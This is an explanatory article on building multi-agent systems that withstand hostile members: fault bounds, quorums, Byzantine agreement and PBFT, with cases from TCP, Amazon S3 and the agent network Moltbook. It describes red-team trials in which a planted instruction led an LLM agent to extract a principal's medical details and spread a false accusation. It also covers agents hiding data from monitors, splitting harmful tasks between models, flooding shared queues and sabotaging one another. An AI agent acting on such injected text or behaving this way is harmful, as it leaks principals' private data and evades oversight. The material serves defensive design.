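# Designing large multi-agent systems that tolerate hostile members

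## What is a hostile member, and what does it mean to tolerate one?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that make their own decisions and affect one another, either by exchanging messages or by changing something they share, such as a market or a set of files. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Many agents now run on large language models and act for people who have never met. The population is all the agents that can affect one another, whether or not they share an owner or a goal. A hostile member is an agent in the population that works against the system's purpose, by design or because an attacker has taken it over. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a multi-agent system can keep working when some of its members are faulty or dishonest.

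Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human principal and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated every agent every few minutes, and it could then post in a public forum, send private messages, pay from a wallet or trade in a marketplace. Agents earned reputation scores from other agents' votes, and those with low scores lost access to some tools.

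The researchers staged a test of how a single lie would spread. An attacker, Alice, got a trusted agent, Bob, to post a false warning that another agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. She then nudged a few other agents to vote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, 108 of them from Bob. Several agents made up supporting evidence. One called the thread a witch hunt and got more downvotes than upvotes. Alice never posted, and nothing in the thread led back to her. The test shows that agents the attacker never contacted can join in supporting a lie. But it was a single case, and the researchers give no count of failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is to succeed.

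### Kinds of member

How many hostile members did that thread have? Alice is one. Bob carried out the attack without his principal's knowledge. The agents that invented evidence may simply have been gullible. Much of the vocabulary for sorting them comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, who classify faults by, among other things, whether anyone meant harm and whether anyone acted deliberately. For a population of agents, five kinds of troublesome member matter:

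- A crashed member has stopped. It sends nothing, which is awkward but at least never false.
- A mistaken member follows the rules and gets things wrong. It still counts as an honest member, because honesty here means keeping to the rules of the system, whatever the quality of the answers.
- A self-interested member breaks the rules only when it gains by doing so. The nearest thing in the 2004 taxonomy is the deliberate fault without malice, such as a corner that a developer knowingly cuts to save money.
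- A compromised member serves an attacker although its principal intended no harm. Bob is an example.
- A malicious member does harm because the party that runs it wants harm done.

A designer often cannot tell from outside why an agent misbehaves. A missing reply may come from a crash, a slow connection or a refusal. A seller's agent that lists a worn coat as new may have misread the photograph, may be trying to get a better price, or may be following instructions that a stranger planted. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents, records every item's condition alongside the agents' messages, so an experimenter can check a listing against the item's actual condition. Live markets seldom have such a record, and even a complete one would not include the agent's motive.

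Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, make the same point about intent. The damage can look identical whether a human ordered it, the agent's training produced it, or a human set a broad goal and the agent chose harmful means to reach it. They still want investigators to establish the cause, because it determines whether the remedy is, for example, tighter limits on user access or a redesigned training reward.

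The diagnosis helps with repair afterwards, but a system that has to keep running in the meantime must work without it. The usual approach is to plan for Byzantine members, which may behave in any way, including telling different things to different agents. The term covers both malice and arbitrary error, so a design that withstands Byzantine members withstands all five kinds on the list, but every crashed or muddled agent reduces the number of attackers it can tolerate.

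### How text turns an agent

Most software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes. A language model receives both as one run of text (the operator's standing instructions, the principal's request, a newly arrived web page or message) and has to infer from the wording which parts to act on. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by writing text that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the people it works for. The attacker can type the text to the model as its user (direct injection) or plant it in material the agent will read later, such as a document or web page (indirect injection). Messages from other agents can also carry indirect injections, and an agent in a trading or posting population cannot do its job without reading those messages.

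In another of the Microsoft Research trials, the attacker told Charlie that it was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's setup and report back. Charlie wrote Bob a friendly questionnaire. Over five messages Bob disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie passed them on. Charlie had obeyed a planted instruction, while Bob had believed a false story. A filter that searched Bob's inbox for the attacker's wording would have found none, because Charlie had written the questions itself. A different agent ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that shape everything an agent does, so the attacker could influence it beyond a single exchange.

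Prompt injection works much more easily on some models than on others. In an earlier simulated market, Microsoft Research found that GPT-4o and two small open models, GPTOSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, were significantly vulnerable to it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the same attacks. Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Better models evidently help against known types of injection, but single-agent tests do not show whether they help as much against a forum full of apparently sincere colleagues.

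Agents can join or leave the hostile group during a run, which complicates the design of a population. An agent that passed every admission check may be working for someone else an hour later, with the same name, owner and good reputation.

### What a threat model must state

A threat model is a written description of the attacker a design should withstand. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) require a threat model to state the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, and the party and property being protected. They distinguish four positions. An attacker may control content outside the system, act through an ordinary user's interface, control one or more members, or control shared machinery such as the message router or the coordinator. Alice's lie and a corrupted vote counter need quite different defences,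 even if both lead to the same false warning on the forum.

A threat model for hostile members must specify how many there may be. The fault bound, written f, is the largest number of Byzantine members for which a design's guarantee holds. The threat model must also specify what the attackers know, such as how the forum ranks posts or which agents vote on a dispute. Security engineers usually assume the worst case for collusion, in which a single adversary directs every compromised machine. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think a similar assumption may suit agents, and add that the coalition can grow during the attack by winning over more members.

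Whether the attacker can adapt matters just as much. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses its behaviour to defeat it, so testing a filter only on a fixed list of bad messages gives no evidence of how it would perform against this attacker. Finally, the threat model must specify whether one party can add members at will, because these added members, called Sybil identities, can make any count of hostile members meaningless.

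The threats to a multi-agent system go beyond lying agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list ten, and do not present the list as complete. Checking which of these require a hostile member shows that a population of agents can cause a lot of trouble without one.

| Threat | What happens | Does it need a hostile member? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private facts leak as agents summarise and pass on their work | No, ordinary operation can do it |
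| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide messages or stolen data inside innocent-looking text | Yes, usually two or more |
| Exploitation | Some agents free-ride on others or hog resources | A self-interested one is enough |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents together overwhelm a target | No, a badly specified goal can have the same effect |
| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker splits a harmful task among agents with different strengths and safeguards | The attacker can use honest ones |
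| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or subvert the agents that monitor them | A misaligned one is enough |
| Cascade attacks | A local failure spreads through the system | One can start it, and so can instability |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Competing incentives wreck a shared resource | No |
| Physical and embodied attacks | A robot feeds false sensor data to its fleet | One compromised robot is enough |
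| Sociotechnical threats | Agents deceive people and institutions on a large scale | Yes, or a hostile principal |

Heterogeneous attacks make it particularly hard to count attackers. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards had been removed. Each model alone produced the requested vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they produced it 43% of the time. Both models are long out of date, but the difficulty remains, because the stronger one contributed only work that looked legitimate, and any inspection of its conduct would have classed it as an honest member.

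### Tolerance as a promise with a limit

Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults, and they expect the specification to name the classes of fault and the conditions of use. For a population of agents, this means that property P holds as long as at most f of the n members are hostile and the stated assumptions hold. A claim that a system is "robust to malicious agents" does not specify P, f, n or the assumptions.

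Take a forum of 100 agents where the platform pins a fraud warning to the top of the page once q different members have confirmed it. The number q is the quorum, the number of matching replies that a system requires before it acts. Suppose that at most 10 members are hostile. With a quorum of 11 or more, they cannot get a false warning pinned on their own, since at least one honest member must have joined them. With a quorum of 90 or less, they cannot block a true warning by keeping silent, provided that every honest member can check the facts and does reply. In general the rule needs

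f < q ≤ n − f,

and a suitable q exists only while f is less than half of n. The calculation also assumes a platform that counts correctly. If the members have to reach agreement among themselves by exchanging messages, the classical limit falls to just under one third.

The two halves of that inequality protect safety and liveness. In distributed computing, safety means that the system never accepts anything wrong, and liveness means that it eventually decides something. A forum that never pins a warning is safe but useless, while pinning every warning immediately would make it live but unsafe. Raising the quorum from 11 to 95 would make a false warning much harder to pass, but ten silent members could then block every true one. A breach of safety happens at a definite moment, which an auditor can find in the log. A breach of liveness is harder to prove because the missing decision might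 still arrive, so in practice operators set a deadline and treat a late answer as a failure.

The inequality guarantees that at least one honest member confirmed the claim, but that member may not have looked into it. In Charlie's case, dozens of agents were willing to repeat the false warning, so a quorum of 11 might well have let it through.

Much of the damage that hostile members do is to make answers slower or somewhat worse, without causing a false decision or preventing a decision. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "degraded mode" for a state in which a system still provides part of its service. A specification can list acceptable modes in advance, such as slow, limited or emergency-only service. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% when two of ten agents turn hostile is a loss of this kind. It shows tolerance only if someone has specified what accuracy the system must keep and against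 which attackers.

### Surviving those already inside

Designers of intrusion-tolerant systems assume that some attackers will get in, and they build the system to keep serving its legitimate users anyway. The system can use redundancy, so that no single member can decide an outcome alone, or it can detect the intruder, cut it off and repair the damage. The older approach to security is to keep attackers out with passwords, identity checks and software patches. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, keeping attackers out is fault prevention and continuing to serve users despite them is fault tolerance. They treat both as means to a service that people can trust.

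Tolerance and prevention depend on each other. A quorum of 11 works against ten hostile members but fails against eleven, so the system has to keep the number at ten or fewer, usually by checking members before they join. Prevention alone works poorly for language-model agents because, as noted above, an attacker who can turn an existing member hostile with a message does not need to join.

### A team of five and a population of thousands

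Suppose a company runs five agents that write and test its software. The company chose the models, wrote their instructions, knows there are five, can read every message, and can switch them all off. If one goes wrong, the most likely cause is a poisoned document or web page, and the other four have no reason to cover for it. One hostile member is already 20% of the team, so voting offers little protection, but the operator can look for the problem by reading the messages.

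An open population has none of these advantages. Its agents answer to principals with different and sometimes opposed interests, their owners can change models or instructions without telling anyone, and they are deployed to read messages from strangers. Microsoft Research distinguishes closed platforms, or "walled gardens", where a company tightly controls how agents interact, from open markets, where the agents of customers and businesses trade freely across ecosystems. Its test platform of 100 agents falls between the team of five and the open market because it has many principals but a single operator who can see all the traffic.

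Moltbook, a social network for agents, is closer to the open end. It had more than 1.5 million agents by late February 2026. 10a Labs's *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over seventeen days. A language-model classifier marked 18.28% of the posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but only 1.48% as explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal credentials. Most of the difference comes from posts marked manipulative, the category where human reviewers most often disagreed with the classifier. The hostile share of the posts is therefore between about 1.5% and 18%, depending on which of these categories count as hostile.

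Neither figure measures the share of members that are hostile, which is needed to apply a fault bound. Coordinated spam campaigns on Moltbook peaked at roughly 5,000 posts in one minute, so a few actors can account for many posts. The entry test, a puzzle meant to admit only agents, did not stop people from posting through agent accounts. An outside analysis cited in *When Agents Talk* estimated that humans may influence a majority of active agent accounts.

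The share of hostile members can also change. Yang and colleagues point out that members of an open system join, leave and create further members during an attack. If 20 of 100 agents are hostile and the owners of 60 honest agents switch them off for the night, the hostile agents go from a fifth of the population to half of those still answering, and the quorum rule that worked in the afternoon no longer has any safe setting. A bound given as a percentage therefore needs a rule for who counts as a member when a decision is made.

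## Why do systems that need full cooperation fail in real use?

A system needs full cooperation when a single member can spoil the result for everyone by breaking the rules or just sending something false. Such a system has a fault bound of zero. These systems are common because they are the easiest to build, since the designer only works out what well-behaved members should do and makes no provision for the others. They work in a trial with a few colleagues, but are more likely to fail as they grow, partly because each new member is another who could spoil the result.

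### The odds of a clean population

Suppose that each member is hostile with probability p, independently of the others. All n members are then honest with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hostile member is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Members (n) | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
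| 5,000 | 39% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

The values of p are only illustrations, but for any p above zero, a large enough population will almost certainly include a hostile member. Better vetting is of limited help, because a designer would have to reduce p to about one in 100,000 to keep the risk at 5% in a population of 5,000.

Running a system longer, like adding more agents to it, raises the chance that at least one agent is compromised. If 100 agents are all honest on the first day, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of falling to a prompt injection, the chance that at least one falls within a year is 97%.

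The formula assumes that agents turn hostile independently, but often they don't, because the same malicious text tends to work on all copies of a model. Suppose 1,000 agents come in ten batches of 100 identical copies, and an attack turns either a whole batch or none of it. With p still at 0.1%, the chance of any hostile member drops from 63% to 1%, but a successful attack now turns 100 agents. A design that tolerates ten hostile members would therefore fail whenever an attack on a batch succeeded, though it would almost never fail if agents were independent.

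A fixed p is also unrealistic because attackers seek out systems that offer money, data or an audience, whereas hardware faults occur at random. In an open system, attackers can also bring their own agents instead of taking over someone else's. So p tends to rise as a system becomes worth attacking, and a low-profile trial with invited users will underestimate it.

A hostile member can damage a system designed to tolerate no faulty members, either because other members act on what it sends without checking it or because nothing limits its use of a shared resource.

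### Taking the receiver's word

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) has carried much of the internet's traffic since the 1980s. A server splits a file into numbered pieces, the receiver acknowledges the pieces as they arrive, and the server uses the acknowledgements to set its speed. It speeds up when they come back promptly. When they indicate that a piece may be missing, it slows down, often by half, because a missing piece can mean that a link is overloaded. Engineers adopted these rules after a series of congestion collapses in the mid-1980s, and the rules work only if everyone follows them.

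So why doesn't everyone cheat? In a talk on the subject, Savage and colleagues offered one explanation, that cheating "requires motive and opportunity". Web servers could easily send too fast but have little to gain by it. People downloading files would like more speed, but their computers only receive data, so they seem to have no way to cheat. (Users of file-sharing networks had both motive and opportunity, and many downloaded without uploading anything.)

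Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999), in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, showed that a receiver can use false reports to drive a standard server to any speed and still get the whole file intact. Acknowledging data before it arrives makes the connection look faster than it is. The weakness was in the published standard, so a server that followed it faithfully was exposed. According to Moncaster, Briscoe and Jacquet (2014), in *A TCP Test to Allow Senders to Identify Receiver Non-Compliance*, even a fairly cautious version of the trick halved the time to download a file over a real network.

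A greedy receiver only takes bandwidth from its neighbours, but an attacker who wants to do harm can send false acknowledgements to many servers at once. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* puts the worst case at a 30-million-fold amplification of the attacker's bandwidth. The servers sending this traffic are all honest members following the standard.

Savage and colleagues also proposed a repair in which the server attaches a random number to each piece and the receiver has to return it. A receiver doesn't know the number until the piece arrives, so it can only slow down its own download by lying. The repair makes no assumptions about how receivers behave. But it needed a change to the message format, and a cheat could always claim to support only the old one. A related scheme, which the internet's standards body published as an experiment, still had no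 implementations in 2014.

The internet kept working despite the flaw. Fifteen years after the 1999 paper, Moncaster and colleagues knew of no evidence that any TCP software was exploiting it, though they added that this might be because no test was widely available. Users who wanted faster downloads also had an easier option, since most "download accelerators" opened several connections at once, which takes more than a fair share of bandwidth without false reports.

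In April 2025 a researcher reported the same weakness in Cloudflare's software for QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP. Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025) says that the company found no sign of exploitation and that the researchers notified the maintainers of ten other QUIC implementations with the same problem. Cloudflare's servers now skip a packet number at unpredictable intervals and close the connection if a client acknowledges the skipped number, a check that works without the client's cooperation.

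The weakness has been public for more than 25 years and the recorded harm is slight, which is evidence against the claim that a rule that relies on trust is bound to fail.

### One wrong bit

Some failures happen without anyone intending harm. By July 2008, Amazon's S3, a service that stores files for other companies, had been running for almost two and a half years. Its servers kept track of one another through a gossip protocol, in which each server passes on what it knows about the system to the servers it contacts, and they pass it on in turn. This let them route requests around failed servers. When one server contacted another about a customer's request, the two gossiped before handling the request.

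On the morning of Sunday, July 20, a handful of these messages each contained one wrong bit. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008), the messages were still readable, but they contained false information about the system. The errors spread from server to server. Soon many servers were spending almost all their time exchanging messages, and few customer requests got through.

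Alarms went off at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers first tried to reduce the load, which had no effect. They took an hour to find that the servers were having trouble communicating with each other, and almost another hour to decide to stop all communication between servers, clear the state of the whole system and start again. Service was back to normal in Europe at 3:10 p.m. and in the United States at 4:58 p.m., more than eight hours after the first alarm.

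Amazon already used checksums to protect customers' files, but not this kind of internal message. A checksum is a short number computed from some data, and it no longer matches if the data changes by accident. Amazon had prepared for servers that crash, but the gossip that let the system survive crashes also spread the false information to every data centre.

Afterwards Amazon added the missing checksums, reduced the amount of gossip about failed servers, set alarms on gossip rates and made a full reset faster. The checksums catch accidental corruption, but they would not stop a server under an attacker's control, because it could compute a valid checksum for a false report. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* calls the failure "very typical" and recommends putting less information into each message, since anything extra can carry corruption. That would also help against a hostile server,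 which would have less information to falsify.

### Open to anyone

Moltbook, a social network for agents, shows what happens when anyone can join with almost no effort. It opened in late January 2026. On January 31 the security company Wiz found that a configuration mistake had left Moltbook's database open to the public. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited how fast one person could register new agents. Most of these accounts were probably idle, since researchers who later collected 40 days of posts found that only about 121,000 accounts had written any.

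Abuse began within days. On January 31, two accounts that probably belonged to a single operator posted 7,179 spam messages, 3% of all the posts that *When Agents Talk* covers. One of the two campaigns included fake system instructions telling the agents reading it to upvote and follow. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) attributes about 32% of all comments to four accounts that acted within a second of one another.

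An even larger group was after money. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the first 61 days and found that 62.8% of them were commands for creating and claiming digital tokens, mostly under a scheme that outside developers had brought to the site. On the busiest day, February 9, such commands made up 96% of 371,221 posts. Calling all of this hostile would be an overstatement. The agents' owners wanted free tokens, and the forum was a convenient ledger because it accepted any text at no charge. But a designer who planned only for conversation would have been unprepared for most of the posts.

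Moltbook let agents check bad content by voting posts and comments up or down, as on Reddit. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. A reputation system can't limit bad content if hardly any members vote against it.

Firm limits worked better than advice on Moltbook, where agents typically fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carry it out step by step. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to the site's instructions. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step on the checklist. The size of each effect is uncertain because the site was young and much else was changing. Li's figures are consistent with these results, showing that the share of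 activity from the four busiest accounts fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours because of the exposed database, an ordinary security blunder unrelated to hostile members. It then came back, and by March the daily number of conversational posts had caught up with the number of token commands. *When Agents Talk* found that malicious posts often appeared in the middle of everyday technical discussions, but it did not measure how many agents obeyed them. The data show how quickly an open platform attracts abuse and how concentrated that abuse can be. Two accounts published every post in the largest group of malicious posts, a trading-signal scam.

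### A queue that nobody attacked

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a failure in which no agent lied and no outsider interfered. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent tried to get its jobs through, and the agents soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. Together these programs flooded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

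At that rate, a single program makes 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 programs could produce the total in an hour. Anthropic does not give the number of agents or say how typical this run was, so the figures illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

None of the agents was hostile, so counting hostile members would not have predicted the failure. Anthropic's account describes no rule limiting how often the agents could check the queue, and it attributes the failure to how alike they were. Agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to make the same choice, even when they have thousands of options. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their branch of the code the same name. One person who checks a queue every second gains a little at the expense of people who check every minute. When all the agents decide to do this at the same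 moment, none of them gains and the queue stops working.

Internet engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s and responded by making every sender slow down when the network is full. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on such rules, but warns that the result would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model cooperates. When Anthropic gave agents conflicting tasks on a shared machine, they sabotaged one another, though many later negotiated a truce. A limit that the queue itself enforces would not depend on the agents' cooperation.

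### Where trusting systems work

A few well-documented failures cannot show how often systems that need full cooperation fail. An outage at Amazon leads to a public explanation, and more than a dozen papers were written about Moltbook within about two months of its launch, but a queue that works for ten years leaves almost no record. Any estimate based on published cases will therefore overstate the failure rate, and there is no obvious way to correct it.

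Many systems that rely on every member being honest do succeed. Paxos, devised by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, and Raft, published by Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout in 2014, are protocols that let a group of servers keep identical copies of a record. Both tolerate lost messages and servers that crash, restart or respond slowly, but not servers that lie. In Raft, one server acts as leader and the rest copy what it sends them, so a dishonest leader could send them false entries. Even so, companies have relied on both protocols for years. Google built its Chubby lock service on Paxos, and etcd, the database where the widely used Kubernetes software stores its settings, runs on Raft.

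This works partly because a typical group has only three to seven servers, all with one owner who chose the software and controls who can connect. If p is 0.01%, a group of five has a 0.05% chance of containing a bad server. A company with 1,000 such groups has a 39% chance of a bad server somewhere among its 5,000 machines, but the false entries would normally stay within one group. S3 also had a single owner and no outside members, but its gossip linked servers in every data centre, so they were in effect one very large group.

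S3's eight-hour failure took up about 0.04% of the time the service had been running. A company that stores photographs might accept that, but a market whose agents make irreversible payments might not survive a single afternoon of false messages. How much cooperation a design can safely assume therefore depends partly on how much damage one failure would do.

The claim that systems which need full cooperation tend to fail is sound under these conditions:

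- The system has so many members, or runs for so long, that a bad one is close to certain.
- Someone can gain more by misbehaving than by any easier and honest route, or else the harm can come about by accident.
- Members act on one another's messages without checking them, or draw on a shared resource without a limit.
- The damage spreads faster than the operator can stop it, or the operator cannot undo it afterwards.

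TCP met the third condition for decades but only partly met the second, because users had a simpler way to speed up their downloads. A group of five Raft servers does not meet the first condition.

A system can come to meet all four without any change to its code. The company from the earlier example, whose five agents write and test its software, might let them read bug reports from the public, then connect them to its suppliers' agents, and then allow them to place orders. Each step gives more strangers a way to send the agents text and a better reason to try, while the agents still trust each other's messages.

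## How many hostile members can a group outvote?

When agents can't rely on one another's messages, an obvious remedy is to give several of them the same job and accept the majority's answer. In the forum that pinned fraud warnings, a vote could withstand any hostile minority because the platform counted the votes and everyone saw the same result. Many systems have no trusted counter, so their members have to collect the votes themselves, and a Byzantine member can send a yes vote to one member and a no vote to another.

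### One traitor among three generals

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe an army camped around a city. Its generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

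The generals can use a method that meets both conditions to hold a vote. Each general takes a turn as commander and announces his opinion. The loyal generals then all have the same list of opinions and can apply the same rule to it.

With three generals and one traitor, no method works if the messages are unsigned. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the second condition obliges Lieutenant 1 to attack. If instead the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages, so he must still attack. But in that case Lieutenant 2 holds an order to retreat and hears from Lieutenant 1 that the order was to attack, so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks the first condition. Roughgarden (2021) gives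 the intuition that an honest member may be able to tell that one of the other two is lying, but not which one.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose someone had a method that let 3f members withstand f traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f members. A single traitor among them would control only f parts, so the method would succeed, and the three generals would have solved a problem that has no solution. A group therefore needs

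n ≥ 3f + 1.

Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound applies even if agreement can be approximate, for example if the loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values he holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds at least two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they received, so they hold the same three values and make the same choice, whatever the commander sent.

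To handle more traitors, the method repeats the relaying, with generals passing on reports about other reports, and the number of messages grows very quickly. Each order takes 9 messages with one traitor among four generals, 156 with two among seven, and 3,609 with three among ten.

### What signatures change

The traitorous lieutenant succeeded because nobody could check what the commander had told him. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order to retreat. The lieutenants can also catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures, loyal lieutenants can agree on an order however many traitors there are. A majority vote built on signed orders still needs an honest majority, because a signature shows who cast a vote but not whether the vote was sincere.

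This improvement depends on the lieutenants knowing how long a message can take, so that they can tell when no more will arrive. On the internet nobody knows the maximum delay in advance, and an attacker can lengthen delays. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied networks where a limit on delay exists but the members don't know it, or where the limit holds only after some unknown moment. In both cases the group again needs at least 3f + 1 members, even with signatures.

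Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) gives a short proof. Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and messages between A and C are very slow. A hears nothing from C, which may have crashed, so A must eventually decide with B alone. C must do the same without A. If B is Byzantine, it can send A a signed message favouring "yes" and C a signed message favouring "no", so A decides yes and C decides no. The two signatures would prove that B lied, but A and C can compare them only after they have decided.

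### Why a quorum is 2f + 1

In that example, two of the three agents made each decision. The two pairs shared only B, the liar. To be safe on a slow network, a design needs a quorum size, q, large enough that any two quorums share at least one honest member.

Two quorums of q members, drawn from a group of n, have at least 2q − n members in common. Up to f of those may be Byzantine, so the overlap has to be at least f + 1:

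2q − n ≥ f + 1.

The quorum also can't exceed n − f, as in the forum. Putting the largest value, q = n − f, into the first condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1 again. In the smallest possible group, n = 3f + 1, so the quorum is 2f + 1 and any two quorums share at least f + 1 members.

With f = 1, there are four members and a quorum is three. Members 1, 2 and 3 might approve one decision, and members 2, 3 and 4 another. Both quorums contain members 2 and 3. At most one member is Byzantine, so at least one of them is honest and will not approve two contradictory decisions, which means the group can't make both. If one member stays silent, the remaining three still form a quorum.

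### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, phase by phase

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a working protocol, usually called PBFT, based on this arithmetic. A group of 3f + 1 servers keeps identical copies of a service, such as a file system or payment ledger, by carrying out the same requests in the same order. One server, the primary, proposes the order, and the others, the backups, check it.

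1. **Request.** A client sends a signed request to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request the next number in the sequence and sends the proposal to the backups. A backup rejects it if the signatures are wrong or if it has already accepted a different request with that number from this primary.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other members. A member treats the request as prepared once it holds the proposal and 2f matching prepare messages from different backups. At that point 2f + 1 members, counting the primary, have endorsed the same number for the same request.
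4. **Commit.** Each member for which the request is prepared announces this to everyone. On collecting 2f + 1 such announcements, its own included, a member carries out the request, after all those with lower numbers.
5. **Reply.** Every member sends its result straight to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 members have sent the same one. At least one of them is honest.

Suppose that in a group of four, member 1 is the primary and is hostile. It assigns number 7 to payment X when writing to member 2, and to payment Y when writing to members 3 and 4. Member 2 needs two prepare messages for X and has only its own, so X stalls. Members 3 and 4 each have two for Y, their own and the other's. If member 1 adds its commit message to theirs, Y goes through and member 2 catches up later. Otherwise, neither payment goes through for the moment. The two payments can't both take number 7, because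 each would need the support of two of the three honest backups, and an honest backup never endorses two requests for the same number.

The group eventually replaces a primary that stalls. Every backup runs a timer while it waits for a request, and asks for a new primary if the timer expires. The change needs the support of 2f + 1 members, so one hostile backup can't force it alone. The next member in a fixed rotation then takes over, which means at most f hostile primaries can serve in a row.

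The commit phase exists because of the handover to a new primary, which has to preserve every request that any honest member may already have carried out. The new primary can't ask the others and go with the majority. Liskov (2010) points out in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that as many as 2f members might name the wrong request, including f liars and f honest members that the old primary misled. Members must therefore produce certificates, which are sets of matching signed messages from 2f + 1 members, to prove that a request was prepared. Any request that an honest member carried out had 2f + 1 commit messages, at least f + 1 of them from honest members with such a certificate. The new primary gathers reports from 2f + 1 members, at least one of which must be among these honest members.

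Slow messages can't cause PBFT to accept two conflicting orders, but an attacker who floods the network can stop it from answering. PBFT guarantees replies only once delays stop growing. It also doesn't keep data secret. Every member normally sees the data it works on, so one hostile member can leak it.

The 1999 version of a file service built on PBFT ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one, though the software did not yet support replacing the primary. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov tested groups of four and seven members, which ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file services. They also added periodic restarts and repairs of every member, whether or not it is suspected of being faulty. The limit on faulty members then applies to a window of perhaps a few minutes instead of the system's whole lifetime.

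### When the answer is a number

PBFT members look for identical replies, but estimates of a price or a temperature seldom match exactly, so the group needs an aggregation rule to combine them. Suppose five agents value a second-hand coat. Four are honest and say $40, $44, $46 and $54, which average $46. The fifth lies. The trimmed mean in this example drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three.

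| The liar says | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $36.80 | $44 | $43.33 |
| $55 | $47.80 | $46 | $48 |
| $1,000 | $236.80 | $46 | $48 |

One liar can push the mean as far as it likes, but a claim of $1,000 moves the median or the trimmed mean no further than a claim of $55 does. By choosing whether to lie high or low, the liar can still shift the median by $2 and the trimmed mean by $4.67.

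The trimmed mean and the median both keep the result within the range of the honest values if there are few enough liars. A trimmed mean that drops f values at each end can tolerate up to f liars. If a lie higher than every honest value survived, the f values dropped from the top would be at least as high, so they would be lies too, and there would be at least f + 1 liars. If a second agent also says $1,000 and the rule still drops only one value at each end, the trimmed mean jumps to $286. The median stays in the honest range as long as the liars are a minority, and for these six values it is $50.

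Keeping the result within the range of honest values guarantees little if honest members disagree widely. If their valuations run from $10 to $200, a liar may still be able to shift the result a long way. The rules also depend on everyone combining the same list. A Byzantine member could send $0 to one colleague and $1,000 to another, who would then compute medians of $44 and $46. PBFT deals with this by having the primary collect 2f + 1 proposed values and put the whole list through the protocol, so each member takes the median of the same list.

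### When members hear only their neighbours

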